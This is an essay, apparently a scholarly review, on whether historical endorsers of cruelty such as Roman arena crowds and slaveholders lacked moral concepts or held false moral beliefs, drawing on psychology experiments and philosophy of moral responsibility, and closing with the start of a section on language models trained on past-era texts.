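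A Roman who praised the games could share all seven values. He could admire a gladiator for bearing pain, respect the magistrate who paid for the show, and think a generous host deserved gratitude. Slaveholders could share them too. Curry and colleagues mention that what people could own varied between societies and sometimes included "each other", so a man who returned a neighbour's runaway slave could see himself as respecting property.

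Alfano and colleagues extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value. They found signs of group loyalty in 90% of the societies, respect for superiors in 84% and fairness in 47%. These figures are probably too high, because when the researchers compared the program's results with the earlier hand coding, it had correctly identified 110 paragraphs about family values but wrongly flagged another 469. Counting words also doesn't distinguish passages that affirm a value from passages that deny it.

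The passages are more informative than the percentages, because several show people applying a rule only within their group. Among the Bedouin, according to one ethnographer, stealing an enemy's cattle "is not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". On the Pacific island of Wogeo, families found it funny when their boys stole vegetables from another village. Both peoples knew what theft was and condemned it among themselves.

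### Harm to strangers

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, come closer to asking about outsiders. They interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and Californian cities. In three of their seven stories, a man steals a stranger's money, cheats a stranger in a market, or rapes a woman he does not know. Averaged across all seven stories, 95% of participants called the act bad or extremely bad. These participants, at least, did not deny that strangers have moral claims.

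However, a stranger may still be a member of one's own society, and the researchers did not ask about enemies, slaves or convicts. Fieldwork that Sperber quotes suggests that Yasawans regard wrongs as more permissible the more distant the victim is. Yasawan villagers are hospitable to visitors but find it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from a neighbour.

Fessler and colleagues then asked the participants to judge each act again under different conditions. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly if they had happened long ago or in a distant society. In four societies, they also judged them less harshly if a local authority had said the act was "not bad", and the results in the other three tended in the same direction. Officials presided over the Roman games, and many of the victims came from distant places. Both facts may have weakened the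 spectators' sense that the killing was wrong. But in the survey these conditions generally made acts seem less bad rather than acceptable, so they could more easily explain why a spectator was indifferent to the killing than why he applauded it.

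## Experiments on how people come to approve of cruelty

Surveys record what people already think, while experiments can test whether people with ordinary moral concepts can be brought to accept cruelty. If they can, then someone can endorse cruelty without lacking the concept of wrongness. Such a result does not show that any particular Roman had the concept, but it removes one reason for thinking he must have lacked it.

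### Thinking less of the victim

Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, studied how people come to terms with suffering they did not cause. Seventy-two female students watched another student learn pairs of nonsense syllables and apparently receive painful electric shocks for her mistakes. She was an accomplice and received no shocks. The observers then rated her on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable, and the researchers compared each rating with the observer's rating of herself.

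Observers who expected the shocks to continue rated the victim about 26 points below themselves. Those who had voted to pay her for correct answers instead, and knew that the vote had succeeded, rated her only 5 points below. Observers who voted for the change but didn't learn the result rated her almost as low as those who expected the shocks to continue. She was rated lowest, at 34 points below, when she had reluctantly agreed to the shocks so that the observers could get their course credit. Lerner and Simmons argued that people need to believe in a just world, where everyone gets what they deserve, and that observers who cannot stop the suffering can protect this belief by deciding that the victim has little worth as a person.

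The students also wrote comments before anyone told them that the shocks were fake. Of the 65 whose comments were clearly favourable or unfavourable, 40 were favourable, including one who said she had enjoyed the experiment very much. One of the critics called it "very cruel". Students who criticised the experiment rated the victim about 5 points below themselves, and those who liked it rated her 24 points below. Both groups had watched the same scene, and there is no reason to think that only one of them understood the word "cruel". Those who approved seem to have held a false belief about the victim's character. However, the students rated whether she was likable or mature, not whether she deserved to be hurt, and a student could call the experiment interesting without having decided that the shocks were right.

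Later studies have found a much weaker effect. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, combined 55 experiments with 5,947 participants and found that seeing or reading about an injustice lowered people's opinion of the victim by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation. The effect was larger in older studies and in studies where the suffering looked real and immediate. These two groups largely overlapped, so it is hard to tell whether the studies' age or their realism mattered, though two new experiments by the same team support realism. If researchers had mostly published results that favoured the theory, the true average could be zero. A Roman at the arena saw real deaths, so his situation was more like the early experiments, but those were small.

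More recent attempts are also discouraging. *Do Injustice and Mortality Salience Impact Secondary Victimization* (2023) reports three experiments in which exposure to injustice had no substantive effect on secondary victimization, such as blaming people who have already suffered. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a Japanese team failed in 2026 to reproduce a related finding about how people defend their social system by disparaging those who do badly in it.

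People may instead keep their distance from victims without thinking badly of them. *Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 studies of this. In the first, 101 people in Britain read about characters who met just or unjust fates, then placed the word "You" nearer to or further from each character's name according to how similar their values seemed. They placed it further from the characters who had met unjust fates. In two of the later studies, participants judged the same misfortune more unjust when it befell someone close to them on the screen than someone far away. This is a mild form of restricted scope, because the participants had a concept of injustice but applied it less firmly to people who seemed remote.

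### Insults and shared responsibility

Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson published a more direct test in 1975. Students acting as supervisors chose how strong a shock to give a group of people who had made poor decisions, though nobody received one. Beforehand, some supervisors overheard an assistant praise the group as perceptive and understanding, and others heard him call it a "rotten, animalistic bunch". Some thought their choice alone would set the shock, and others thought the researchers would average it with other supervisors' choices.

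Both the insult and the shared responsibility made students harsher, and the insult had the greater effect. Students who had heard the insult also offered more justifications for punishing the group. They evidently still thought that hurting people needed a justification, which is a sign of competence with moral concepts.

Bandura thought the insult worked by dehumanizing the group, making its members seem less than human. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) object in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* that the insult presumably also made the students dislike the group, an effect nobody measured. "Rotten" is a criticism of someone's character, which people seldom direct at animals, so the students may simply have believed that they were punishing bad people.

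Sharing responsibility affects a different belief. A supervisor who is one of three people choosing the shock can think it is too strong but still believe he is not really the one giving it. Likewise, a spectator who shouted for a man's death along with thousands of others could have thought the decision was not his own.

In *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002), Bandura included both effects in a longer list of ways people switch off their own moral standards. They describe harmful conduct as honourable, give it a sanitised name, compare it with something worse, play down the damage or blame the victims. The theory assumes that people have moral standards, so it cannot prove that past endorsers had any.

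### Serving a cause

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments show people acting cruelly, but less clearly approving of cruelty. In the version he published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give a learner increasingly strong shocks for wrong answers. The learner, an actor in another room, pounded on the wall at 300 volts. Twenty-six of the men continued to the maximum of 450 volts, although many sweated, trembled and protested. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated another version but stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be released. About 70% of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's.

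Milgram thought that participants who obeyed stopped feeling responsible and saw themselves as instruments of an authority. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have argued that many of them instead believed in the cause of science. They point out that participants responded better to appeals to the needs of the experiment than to plain orders. In Burger's experiment, nobody obeyed the final prompt, which told people they had no other choice. However, the experimenter used that prompt only on people who had already resisted three others, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

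Haslam, Reicher and colleagues also read comments that Milgram's participants sent him afterwards, and found that many were pleased to have contributed to research. But by then Milgram had told them that the shocks were fake and the study was important, so their comments are poor evidence of what they thought while they were pressing the switches.

If Haslam and Reicher are right, some of these men endorsed cruelty. A man who thinks that hurting the learner is wrong but that the value of the research outweighs the wrong has a false moral belief about how much pain a study of memory can justify, but he does not reject any of the moral fixed points. He may also have a false factual belief, because the experimenter assured participants that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage.

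### Satisfaction at a cheat's pain

The neuroscientist Tania Singer and colleagues (2006) studied what people feel when someone who has behaved badly gets hurt. Thirty-two volunteers, half of them men, played a money game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who played unfairly. The volunteers then lay in a brain scanner and watched as each actor apparently received painful stimulation to the hand. When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in regions that also respond to one's own pain. In men, this response was much weaker for the unfair player, and a region associated with reward became more active, especially in those who said they wanted revenge.

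Sixteen men are a small sample from which to generalize about men. Singer and colleagues also noted that the sex difference might have arisen because the punishment was physical. But the result shows how a person could feel pleasure at someone's suffering without any false belief about whether the victim suffers, since a man who enjoys a cheat's pain has to know that the cheat is in pain. The same pattern would explain how a Roman crowd could pity elephants but not the convicts who fought them.

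A change in sympathy is not in itself a moral judgement, and the volunteers did not say that the unfair player ought to be hurt. Someone who took his own satisfaction at the player's pain as a sign that the player deserved it would have formed a false moral belief from a feeling.

### Violence that seems morally required

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argued that most people who commit violence think it is right, and often that it is their duty. A brother who kills his sister to restore the family's honour believes he is doing what a good brother has to do, not giving in to temptation. In Fiske and Rai's view, people use violence to create, repair and end relationships as their community thinks they should. The book describes these beliefs without defending them.

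If this is right, many people who do terrible things are already using moral concepts, and their errors are about what morality requires. But it is hard to tell a sincere motive from an excuse. A man who kills his sister may also be protecting his own standing, and he would talk about honour whether or not he sincerely believed the killing was right.

*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) tested one consequence of the thesis. The researchers reasoned that people who hurt others for gain will find it easier if they see their victims as less than human, because the suffering then matters less to them, but that people who want to punish need a victim who can deserve the pain, feel it and understand why it is happening. Participants rated victims' humanity, defined as the capacity to plan, feel pain, love and hate, from 1 to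 5.

| What participants considered | Number | Harm for gain | Harm as deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying sweatshop goods and experimenting on animals, or executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers | 187 | Those who saw less humanity in the victims approved more (correlation −0.39) | No relation (−0.01) |
| Drone strikes that kill Iraqi civilians, or ISIS terrorists | 101 | Those who saw less humanity approved more (−0.34) | No reliable relation (0.11) |
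| Breaking a man's thumb for $2 million, or because he recruits poor women into prostitution | 363 | More willing, on a 7-point scale, if he was only "a man" (4.64) than if he had a name and personality (3.90) | No difference (4.04 and 4.13) |
| Pricking a stranger's finger for $10, or because he is evil | 352 | Imagining it lowered his perceived humanity from 4.46 to 3.91 | A slight rise, from 3.78 to 3.98 |
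| The same, but the stranger is asleep | 362 | No reliable change (2.85 and 2.99) | Imagining it raised his perceived humanity from 2.98 to 3.60 |

The results generally fit the theory, but some of the evidence is weak. In the thumb experiment, the difference between the two motives was only marginally significant. In the first two experiments, participants rated the victims well above 4 out of 5 on average, so the correlations depend mostly on small differences among people who all saw the victims as close to fully human. It is also doubtful that killing enemy soldiers belongs with punishment, since many people who accept such killing think a conscript has done nothing to deserve death.

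In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated one result from each of 26 online studies, and 14 replicated. Their test of Rai and colleagues had 855 participants, compared with 182 for the original result, and FORRT records it as a success. This supports one finding but provides little evidence about the other four experiments.

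These experiments suggest that different endorsers of cruelty made different errors. A plantation owner wanted labour, not revenge, and it would have suited him to believe that slaves felt little. The finger-pricking experiment suggests that this false factual belief may result from the wish to profit as well as encourage it. People who refused to pray for a regicide thought he deserved his agony, so they had no reason to believe he could not feel it. Their error was a false moral belief about what a criminal deserves.

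### Whether perpetrators see their victims as human

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith disagrees with much of this. In *Less Than Human* (2011) and later books, he argues that perpetrators of genocide and slavery have often literally believed that their victims were subhuman, even though they could see that the victims looked human. People tend to think that each kind of creature has a hidden essence, he says, so they can suppose that someone with a human face has the essence of a rat. On this view, many endorsers of cruelty had a false belief about what their victims were.

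The philosopher Kate Manne replies that seeing people as human may make us hate them more. She discusses Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and said he was punishing women for ignoring him. He was enraged because he thought women could choose whom to love and had not chosen him. The psychologist Harriet Over adds that propagandists call their victims criminals and traitors as well as vermin, and only a human being can be a traitor. Perpetrators also humiliate their victims, put them on trial and tell them why they are suffering, which would make no sense if the perpetrators really thought their victims were rats. Over and Manne think that people usually call others animals to degrade them, while knowing that they are human.

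Smith has answered that perpetrators think of their victims as human and subhuman at once, and that this contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous. This would explain the humiliation, but it also makes his theory harder to test, because evidence that perpetrators recognised their victims' humanity no longer counts against it.

Psychologists have tried to settle the matter by measuring dehumanization and dislike separately. *Attribution of undesirable character traits rather than trait based dehumanization* (Brennan et al., 2024) supports Over's view. It found that participants' punishment of outsiders depended on whether they thought the outsiders had bad traits, not on whether they thought the outsiders lacked human ones.

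Landry and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a blunter measure, in which participants see a row of figures from a stooped ancestor to an upright human and rate how human or how evolved a group is. They combined studies with 128,022 participants and found that people who rated a group as less human were more likely to support violence against it (a correlation of 0.35). This remained true after they controlled for dislike, whereas dislike barely predicted support for violence once they controlled for dehumanization. However, most of those studies measured dislike only as coldness, which is a weak substitute for hatred.

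They therefore ran new surveys with 3,773 people, including Russians and Ukrainians rating each other during the war, and Israelis and Palestinians a month after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Besides coldness, they measured anger, disgust, hatred and beliefs about the other side's immorality. Dehumanization still predicted support for extreme violence, such as war crimes, in all seven samples.

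They also asked 1,180 people who gave low ratings what they meant. About 59% said they meant it literally, and the rest said they were expressing some other attitude. This is the best evidence so far that such talk is often more than an insult. But the literal answer covered anyone who believed "in some sense" that the group was truly less than human. Someone who knows that terrorists are members of our species, but thinks that what they did puts them beneath humanity, could honestly choose it.

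Much of the dispute may come from using "dehumanization" to mean two things. Rai and colleagues asked whether victims can think and feel, and Landry and colleagues asked how high they rank. A person can believe that a terrorist feels pain as much as anyone else and still rank him with animals. In the combined studies, low ratings were most strongly associated with support for violence when the targets were wartime enemies or people who had broken moral rules. Rai and colleagues would expect perpetrators to regard these targets as fully human.

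Someone who believes that a group cannot suffer has made a factual mistake. Ranking a group as low is often a moral judgement, and it can limit whom other moral concepts cover, so that the rules against killing seem not to protect people who are thought not to count. Someone can hold either view and still have the concept of wrongness. The Ukrainians and Russians in these surveys presumably knew that murder was wrong, and many were angry because they thought the other side had committed it.

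### From volunteers to Roman crowds

Fagan (2011), in *The lure of the arena*, used modern psychology to explain why so many Romans went to the games. Fagan thought that earlier historians had missed much of the attraction because they mostly asked what the games meant in Roman culture, for example as a celebration of the empire's violence. Romans sat in the amphitheatre by rank, surrounded by people like themselves. Research on groups suggests that this would have strengthened their sense of belonging and the contempt they already felt for the slaves and criminals in the arena. Gladiators also offered the suspense of sport. Research on modern audiences suggests that people enjoy seeing harm come to characters they dislike, especially if it seems deserved.

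*Romans like us*, the title of Carter's (2015) review of Fagan's book, fairly describes the book's thesis, which is the opposite of the claim that Romans reasoned like children. Fagan also compiled examples of violent spectacles from many other societies. In another review, *The Lure of the Arena*, Palaima (2011) quotes Fagan's conclusion that "the Romans were by no means alone" in finding such sights appealing.

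Those parallels make it unlikely that enjoying the arena required a defect peculiar to Romans. They are less helpful in explaining why Rome built hundreds of amphitheatres and other societies built none. If everyone has the same psychology, the difference must come from something else, such as politics, slavery or religion, so the cultural historians were right to look there too. Fagan also mainly asked why people were drawn to the games, not whether they thought them right. Alypius, for example, was drawn to the shows even though he had condemned them beforehand.

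Drawing conclusions about ancient crowds from modern volunteers is risky for other reasons. Rai and colleagues recruited Americans online and paid them 25 cents each. In the studies that Landry and colleagues combined, 97% of the results came from the United States, Britain and Germany. Researchers cannot ethically show anyone a real killing, so they rely on actors, stories and pinpricks. The failed replication in Japan suggests that effects found in one modern country may not appear even in another modern country.

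The students in Kentucky and the Romans may also have started with different beliefs. The students had presumably grown up believing that nobody should torture a classmate, and they had a few minutes to reconcile that belief with what they saw. A Roman whose father took him to the games as a boy may have had no belief that conflicted with what he saw there. Because the experiments show how people get around a moral objection they already have, they apply best to Romans who had such an objection. The excuses that Cicero and Seneca discuss suggest that at least some educated Romans did.

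## What each diagnosis implies for judging past moral views

Few philosophers who write about responsibility accept the simple rule that past endorsers of cruelty deserve leniency if they lacked the relevant moral concepts and blame if they held false moral beliefs. Some excuse many people who had false beliefs, and others hold views that imply even people without the concepts could be to blame. The rule is modeled on the courts, which usually excuse a defendant who could not tell right from wrong, but not one who could and judged badly.

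### Blame and the ability to know better

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he sends people to prison or the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and on reflection he approves of the kind of man he is. Wolf thinks he is still not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to know better. She argues that responsibility requires sanity, which she defines as the ability to recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, including what is right and wrong. She suggests that slaveowners in the 1850s may be less than fully responsible for a similar reason.

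Wolf's test is about what a person could have come to see, so neither diagnosis settles whether he is to blame. A slaveowner who lacked the concept of wrongness would presumably fail the test. But a slaveowner who had the concept might fail too, if his upbringing made him unable to see that it applied to how he treated slaves. And someone with a poor grasp of the concept might pass, if he had every opportunity to improve it.

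Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, reaches a similar result by comparing two men. Gus punches an old woman on the subway because a drug has destroyed his self-control. Ed walks across private land without realising it is private. Whether they are to blame depends on how Gus became incompetent and why Ed was ignorant. Gus is to blame if he took the drug deliberately, but not if someone drugged him. Ed is to blame if he carelessly missed the signs, but not if he kept a reasonable lookout, even though he could have checked the property records.

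Rosen (2003) argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* that ignorance of moral principles excuses people in the same way. He defends the general principle that people who act from moral ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. His example is a Sumerian lord who buys people captured in battle, forces them to work and separates families. As Rosen tells it, nobody in the ancient Near East had ever objected to slavery on principle. The lord may have been as careful and reflective as anyone could expect, and only "a miracle of moral vision" would have shown him a reason to act differently. Rosen concludes that the lord acts wrongly but is not to blame.

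A false moral belief can excuse someone as fully as incompetence can, but whether it does depends on the historical facts. Sumerian slaves left no record of what they thought about slavery, but some of them ran away, and the oldest surviving law code, from the Sumerian city of Ur, sets a reward for returning them. Running away is not an objection on principle, but it should have given a reflective lord reason to question slavery.

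By the time of Aristotle, Cicero and the American slaveholders, the objections were well known. Aristotle could hardly have claimed Rosen's excuse in any case, because he thought ignorance of general moral truths was itself blameworthy. *Moral Idiots and Blameless Brutes* interprets him as holding that ordinary people learn enough about morality when very young.

Someone who has heard the objections may have a different excuse. If President Truman was wrong to bomb Hiroshima, but decided to do it after a searching review of the moral arguments on both sides, Rosen would not blame him. Muyart de Vouglans, who studied Beccaria's case against torture and wrote a reply, could claim to have done the same. Many readers will think this excuses too much. Rosen also says the victims of blameless wrongdoers are morally obliged to forgive them. If that applies to the Sumerian lord, his slaves would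 have owed him forgiveness, which is hard to believe.

### Ignorance that people choose

In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), Michele Moody-Adams argues that much of the ignorance that seems to excuse past wrongdoers was "affected", meaning they chose not to know what they could and should have known. People who benefit from a practice have a motive not to examine it. She also denies that a culture can make anyone do anything, because a culture survives only if individuals keep choosing to carry it on.

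But someone can benefit from a belief he would have held anyway, so a motive doesn't prove that he avoided the question, and her reply needs evidence that he did. There is some evidence of this for American slaveholders, who banned slaves from learning to write and drove ministers like Brisbane out of the South, but less for an ordinary Roman spectator, who gained only an afternoon's entertainment.

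The kind of ignorance also matters. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, distinguishes someone who has never thought about an issue, someone who has thought about it and reached a false belief, and someone who cannot decide. A person who can't decide whether a killing is wrong but kills anyway is taking a chance with another person's life, so his uncertainty is a poor excuse. Guerrero also points out that ignorance explains a slaveholder's conduct only if he would have acted differently had he known that slavery was wrong. Patrick Henry kept his slaves even though he knew that slavery was wrong.

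Another of Guerrero's examples resembles the case of slaveholders who said their slaves felt little. A dogsitter who has read Descartes believes dogs are machines that cannot feel pain. He repeatedly rolls a heavy wheelbarrow over a dog's tail to save himself a few steps. The dog yelps each time, and the dogsitter never opens the magazines on his coffee table, from which he could learn that he is wrong. He has no trouble with moral concepts and his false belief is a factual one, but he is plainly to blame.

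### Whether moral ignorance excuses anyone

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, argues that moral ignorance does not excuse people the way factual ignorance can. Suppose Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she blamelessly believes it is sugar. Nothing she knows counts against what she is doing. An ancient slaveholder who thinks slavery is permissible, however, knows that he is enslaving someone. Harman thinks this knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy, even if he has been perfectly responsible in forming his moral beliefs. In her view, people are morally obligated to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions, and someone whose upbringing gave him false moral beliefs has had the bad luck of becoming, in some respects, a bad person.

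Harman acknowledges that she has not argued for this view independently. She relies on cases in which most people would assign blame. In one, a man raised in a Mafia family kills a shop owner for refusing to pay protection money. He sincerely believes he owes loyalty to the family and nothing to outsiders, and he thinks people who disagree have been fooled. His moral concepts have a restricted scope, much like those of a Roman who thought nobody owed anything to captives. Rosen could reply that the killer is blameless too if he formed his beliefs responsibly, but few people would accept that about a murderer in their own city.

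Harman's view also weakens the excuse that incompetence seemed to provide. Following Nomy Arpaly, she suggests that an action is blameworthy if it comes from caring too little about what matters morally, such as other people's suffering. A person can care about suffering without having the concept of wrongness, as a small child does when trying to comfort a crying friend. So a spectator who saw a man's terror and did not care might be to blame even if the spectator lacked that concept. If this is right, the choice between the two diagnoses makes little difference to blame.

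Mason (2024), in *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, takes a position between Rosen's and Harman's. She thinks ordinary blame is appropriate only for people who share enough of our basic moral framework that they should have known better. By this she means that they could have reached a better answer from premises they already accepted if they had tried harder, even if they did not secretly know it. She thinks most people who hold racist or sexist views meet this condition. JoJo does not, because he could reach a better answer only with extensive help, so he is open only to a more detached kind of blame.

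Mason's threshold is close to the line between incompetence and false belief, and is easier to apply to the historical cases than Wolf's test. Thornwell already believed that slaves were his brothers and that he should love his neighbour as himself, so he had the premises he needed. So did Pliny the Younger, who knew what pity and cruelty were.

### Blame across historical distance

The book of Genesis calls Noah blameless among his contemporaries. Arpaly, in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, calls this phrase odd because "blameless" sounds absolute, but "among his contemporaries" makes it relative to a terrible generation. The medieval commentator Rashi recorded that some rabbis thought Noah would have been even more righteous among better people, while others thought he would have counted for nothing beside Abraham.

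Bernard Williams held that judging people from very different societies can lose its point, a view he called the "relativism of distance". If another way of life is a real option for us, we have to decide what we think of it. But nobody today can become a Bronze Age chief, and Williams thought there was little point in calling such a life right or wrong. He allowed that justice might be an exception, which matters here because injustice is the usual charge against slavery. Rosen doubts that distance is what excuses the Sumerian lord. If explorers discovered a traditional slaveholding society today, we would have to decide what to do about it, but Rosen thinks we should still hesitate to blame its slaveholders.

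Like Williams, Miranda Fricker accepts a relativity to time and place, but she applies it only to blame, not to moral judgement in general. Her example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, set in the 1950s. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of killing her fiancé, but his father, Herbert Greenleaf, dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Fricker thinks Greenleaf treats her unjustly. But if his society had not yet developed the ideas needed to criticise this kind of prejudice, he could have done better only through an exceptional moral judgement, and we cannot blame people for making routine ones. We can still be disappointed in him, because a few people do make exceptional judgements.

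Disappointment seems about the right response to Pliny, who congratulated his friend on a gladiatorial show some forty years after Seneca had condemned killing people for sport. It seems too mild a response to Calhoun, because by 1837 the case against slavery was so familiar that at least a well-read senator like him no longer needed exceptional insight to reject slavery.

### Whether people answer for their concepts

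An endorser who was incompetent might still be responsible for his incompetence. Fredericks, in *Moral Responsibility for Concepts, Continued*, argues that people can be morally responsible for grasping the concepts they do and for whether they think in terms of them. By "responsible" she means that others can fairly ask them to justify themselves, which leaves open whether they deserve blame. She argues that the concepts people use reflect their values. For example, someone who thinks about foreigners in terms of a slur shows what he thinks they are worth. Learning a concept also takes some initiative, so a teacher can explain an idea many times to a student who never takes it in.

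This account fits people who had a concept but withheld it from certain cases. We could fairly ask a slaveholder why he called other men's floggings cruel but never his own. The account fits complete incompetence less well. Fredericks says that further argument is needed to show that people are responsible for concepts they have not grasped. It seems harsh to demand a justification from someone if nobody had ever explained the concept to them.

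### Whose disagreement counts

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau do not count people who reject the moral fixed points as competent dissenters. Someone already sure that killing people for sport is wrong can use this view to explain why others disagree, but it begs the question for someone still asking whether to be sure.

The philosopher David Christensen argues that when you decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you should set aside your reasoning about the disputed matter. In his best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Neither can dismiss the other just for getting the sum wrong. They would need a separate reason, such as one of them having drunk more wine.

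Applying this rule to the arena means judging a Roman's reliability by his other moral opinions. Modern readers share most of Cicero's opinions about bribery, gratitude and keeping promises, so his qualified defence of the games should worry us somewhat. A nihilist who rejected every fixed point would worry us less, because we would have little common ground on which to judge him reliable. Nearly all the endorsers who left a record resemble Cicero more than the nihilist, which makes past endorsers harder to dismiss.

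An endorser could also bring the same charge against us. Evers and Streumer imagine an "anti-moralist" who uses a rival concept, wrong-anti, to guide his conduct and blame just as we use "wrong". He thinks it is a conceptual truth that *stopping* people from slaughtering others for recreation is wrong-anti. If we call him irrational, he can call us irrational-anti. Most nonnaturalists would reply that some acts really are wrong and nothing is really wrong-anti. Evers and Streumer argue that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau cannot easily say this if wrongness requires only the right concept and some ordinary facts for it to apply to.

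Real endorsers were not anti-moralists, but they could have made a simpler version of the charge. Thornwell might have said that abolitionists who denied a master's rights did not understand what a right was. To avoid a stalemate, we need a reason to distrust him that does not assume slavery was wrong. Slaveholders profited from slavery, southern courts generally did not let Black people testify against white people, and many owners falsely believed their slaves were contented. Any of these would make people unreliable judges of any question.

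Slaveholders' bias and bad information mean that past and present moral views are not simply two draws in Dogramaci's moral lottery. But anyone who discounts slaveholders' views for these reasons no longer needs to claim that their moral concepts were deficient.

The diagnosis also affects how far to trust an endorser on other subjects. If Aristotle had a poor grasp of moral concepts in general, his account of friendship would be suspect too. If he instead held false beliefs about who was fit to be free, readers can reject those beliefs and still learn from his account of friendship, while checking whether it assumes that only free men could be friends.

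### From past error to present error

If capable people were badly wrong about slavery and torture, people today may be badly wrong about something too. Evan Williams, in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), argues that this is likely:

1. Almost every past society committed serious, large-scale wrongs without realising it.
2. There is no good reason to think that our society is an exception.
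3. Therefore our society is probably committing such wrongs too.

He adds a second argument that does not depend on history. A society could be going terribly wrong in many ways, for instance in how it treats animals, prisoners, the foreign poor or future generations. Each possibility may seem unlikely, but the chance that at least one is real can be much higher. If there were ten independent possibilities, each with a 5% chance of being real, that chance would be about 40%.

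The obvious objection to the second premise is that people today have abolished legal slavery, know more about the world, and hear more often from those whom a practice harms. These are real advantages, but a society can correct many errors and still have serious ones left. The reformers of 1807, for example, could have congratulated themselves on abolishing the slave trade while Britain still hanged people for theft.

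Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. We know that past societies did wrong only by relying on our own moral judgement, which the conclusion gives us reason to distrust. But the conclusion is only that we are wrong about something. A historian may believe every sentence in her book and still expect it to contain a mistake. Likewise, the argument is no reason to doubt that slavery was wrong.

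It also does not show where the mistakes are. Kwame Anthony Appiah suggested some signs of a mistaken practice in a 2010 newspaper article: people have usually heard the case against it already, its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity, and its beneficiaries avoid learning the details. These signs fit slavery fairly well, though its American defenders also offered moral arguments. Evan Williams recommends treating moral inquiry as urgent and keeping institutions flexible, so that a society can change quickly once it finds an error.

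If past endorsers of cruelty lacked moral concepts that we have, we might still lack others. They did not notice that anything was missing, and we might not notice either. Lacking a concept would be worse than having a false belief, because people can find a false belief through argument, using concepts they already have, whereas people who lack a concept may be unable even to state what they are getting wrong.

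### What moral progress consists of

The two diagnoses also imply different accounts of moral progress. If past endorsers held false beliefs, progress meant correcting them, as when doctors gave up bloodletting. If they had a poor grasp of moral concepts, progress was more like learning a skill. If they had different concepts altogether, progress meant replacing those concepts, and we would need a reason to think the new ones were better.

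Moody-Adams thinks that people have always had the fundamental moral concepts within reach. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she argues that progress in moral belief consists mostly in understanding these concepts more deeply. She thinks such progress is local, so people can recognise it without knowing what a perfectly just society would look like. Much of the history of abolition fits her account, since abolitionists appealed to principles that slaveholders already accepted.

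Moody-Adams's account is less convincing where reformers needed a new concept, as in Congdon's example of sexual harassment. She could say that the new concept only made an old one, such as respect, more specific. That is plausible, but if every new concept counts as a deeper understanding of an old one, no historical case could count against her account.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell avoid this problem in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) by treating improved concepts as one kind of moral progress among several. Other kinds include acting better on existing beliefs, recognising the moral standing of more people or animals, and ceasing to condemn harmless conduct such as lending money at interest. People who condemned all interest had the concept of wrongness but applied it too widely.

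Buchanan and Powell are most interested in how morality came to include outsiders. They argue that human moral psychology is flexible, so people who face disease, violence and competition from other groups tend to develop moralities that favour their own group, while people in safer conditions can include strangers. This explains why past moral concern was limited in scope without supposing that anyone lacked a concept. It also implies that progress can reverse if conditions get worse. Safety is evidently not enough to make a morality inclusive, because the Romans built many of their amphitheatres during the most peaceful and prosperous centuries of the empire. Buchanan and Powell can reply that good conditions only make inclusive morality possible, and that people still have to argue and organise for it.

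### Diagnoses that vary by person, practice and concept

The diagnosis can differ from one past endorser to another, and even among one endorser's beliefs. A boy whose father took him to the games every year may never have asked whether the killing was wrong. Rosen would probably excuse him, and his approval is weak evidence about morality because he never considered the question. Muyart did consider whether torture was wrong, so his opinion deserves more weight. Whether he also deserves more blame is disputed. Rosen might count his careful reflection as an excuse, while Harman would say he knew he was defending torture.

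Diagnoses can also differ between concepts. A Roman could have a firm grasp of cruelty, apply justice only to citizens, and lack the concept of a human right. He would then have been mistaken about justice and incompetent with the concept of a human right, and both might have contributed to his approval of the same show. Mason leaves room for borderline cases, including societies moving from one morality to another and Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape while believing that this is wrong. His sympathy is a better guide than his moral beliefs, and it isn't obvious how well he understands the word "wrong".

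A person can apply the same concept well to one practice and badly to another. Seneca saw that the midday killings were murder. In another letter he urged masters to dine with their slaves and treat them as fellow human beings, but he did not propose freeing them.

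## Language models trained on the texts of past eras

Researchers have recently built language models that learn only from the writing of a past era and can respond to questions its writers never considered. These models can help show which moral judgements and distinctions the surviving texts support, but they cannot reveal what an individual thought, such as whether Pliny the Younger would have considered it harsh to send an innocent man into the arena. AI developers also have different reasons to use or avoid old texts depending on whether past endorsers of cruelty lacked moral concepts or held false moral beliefs.

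### How a model picks up an era's judgements

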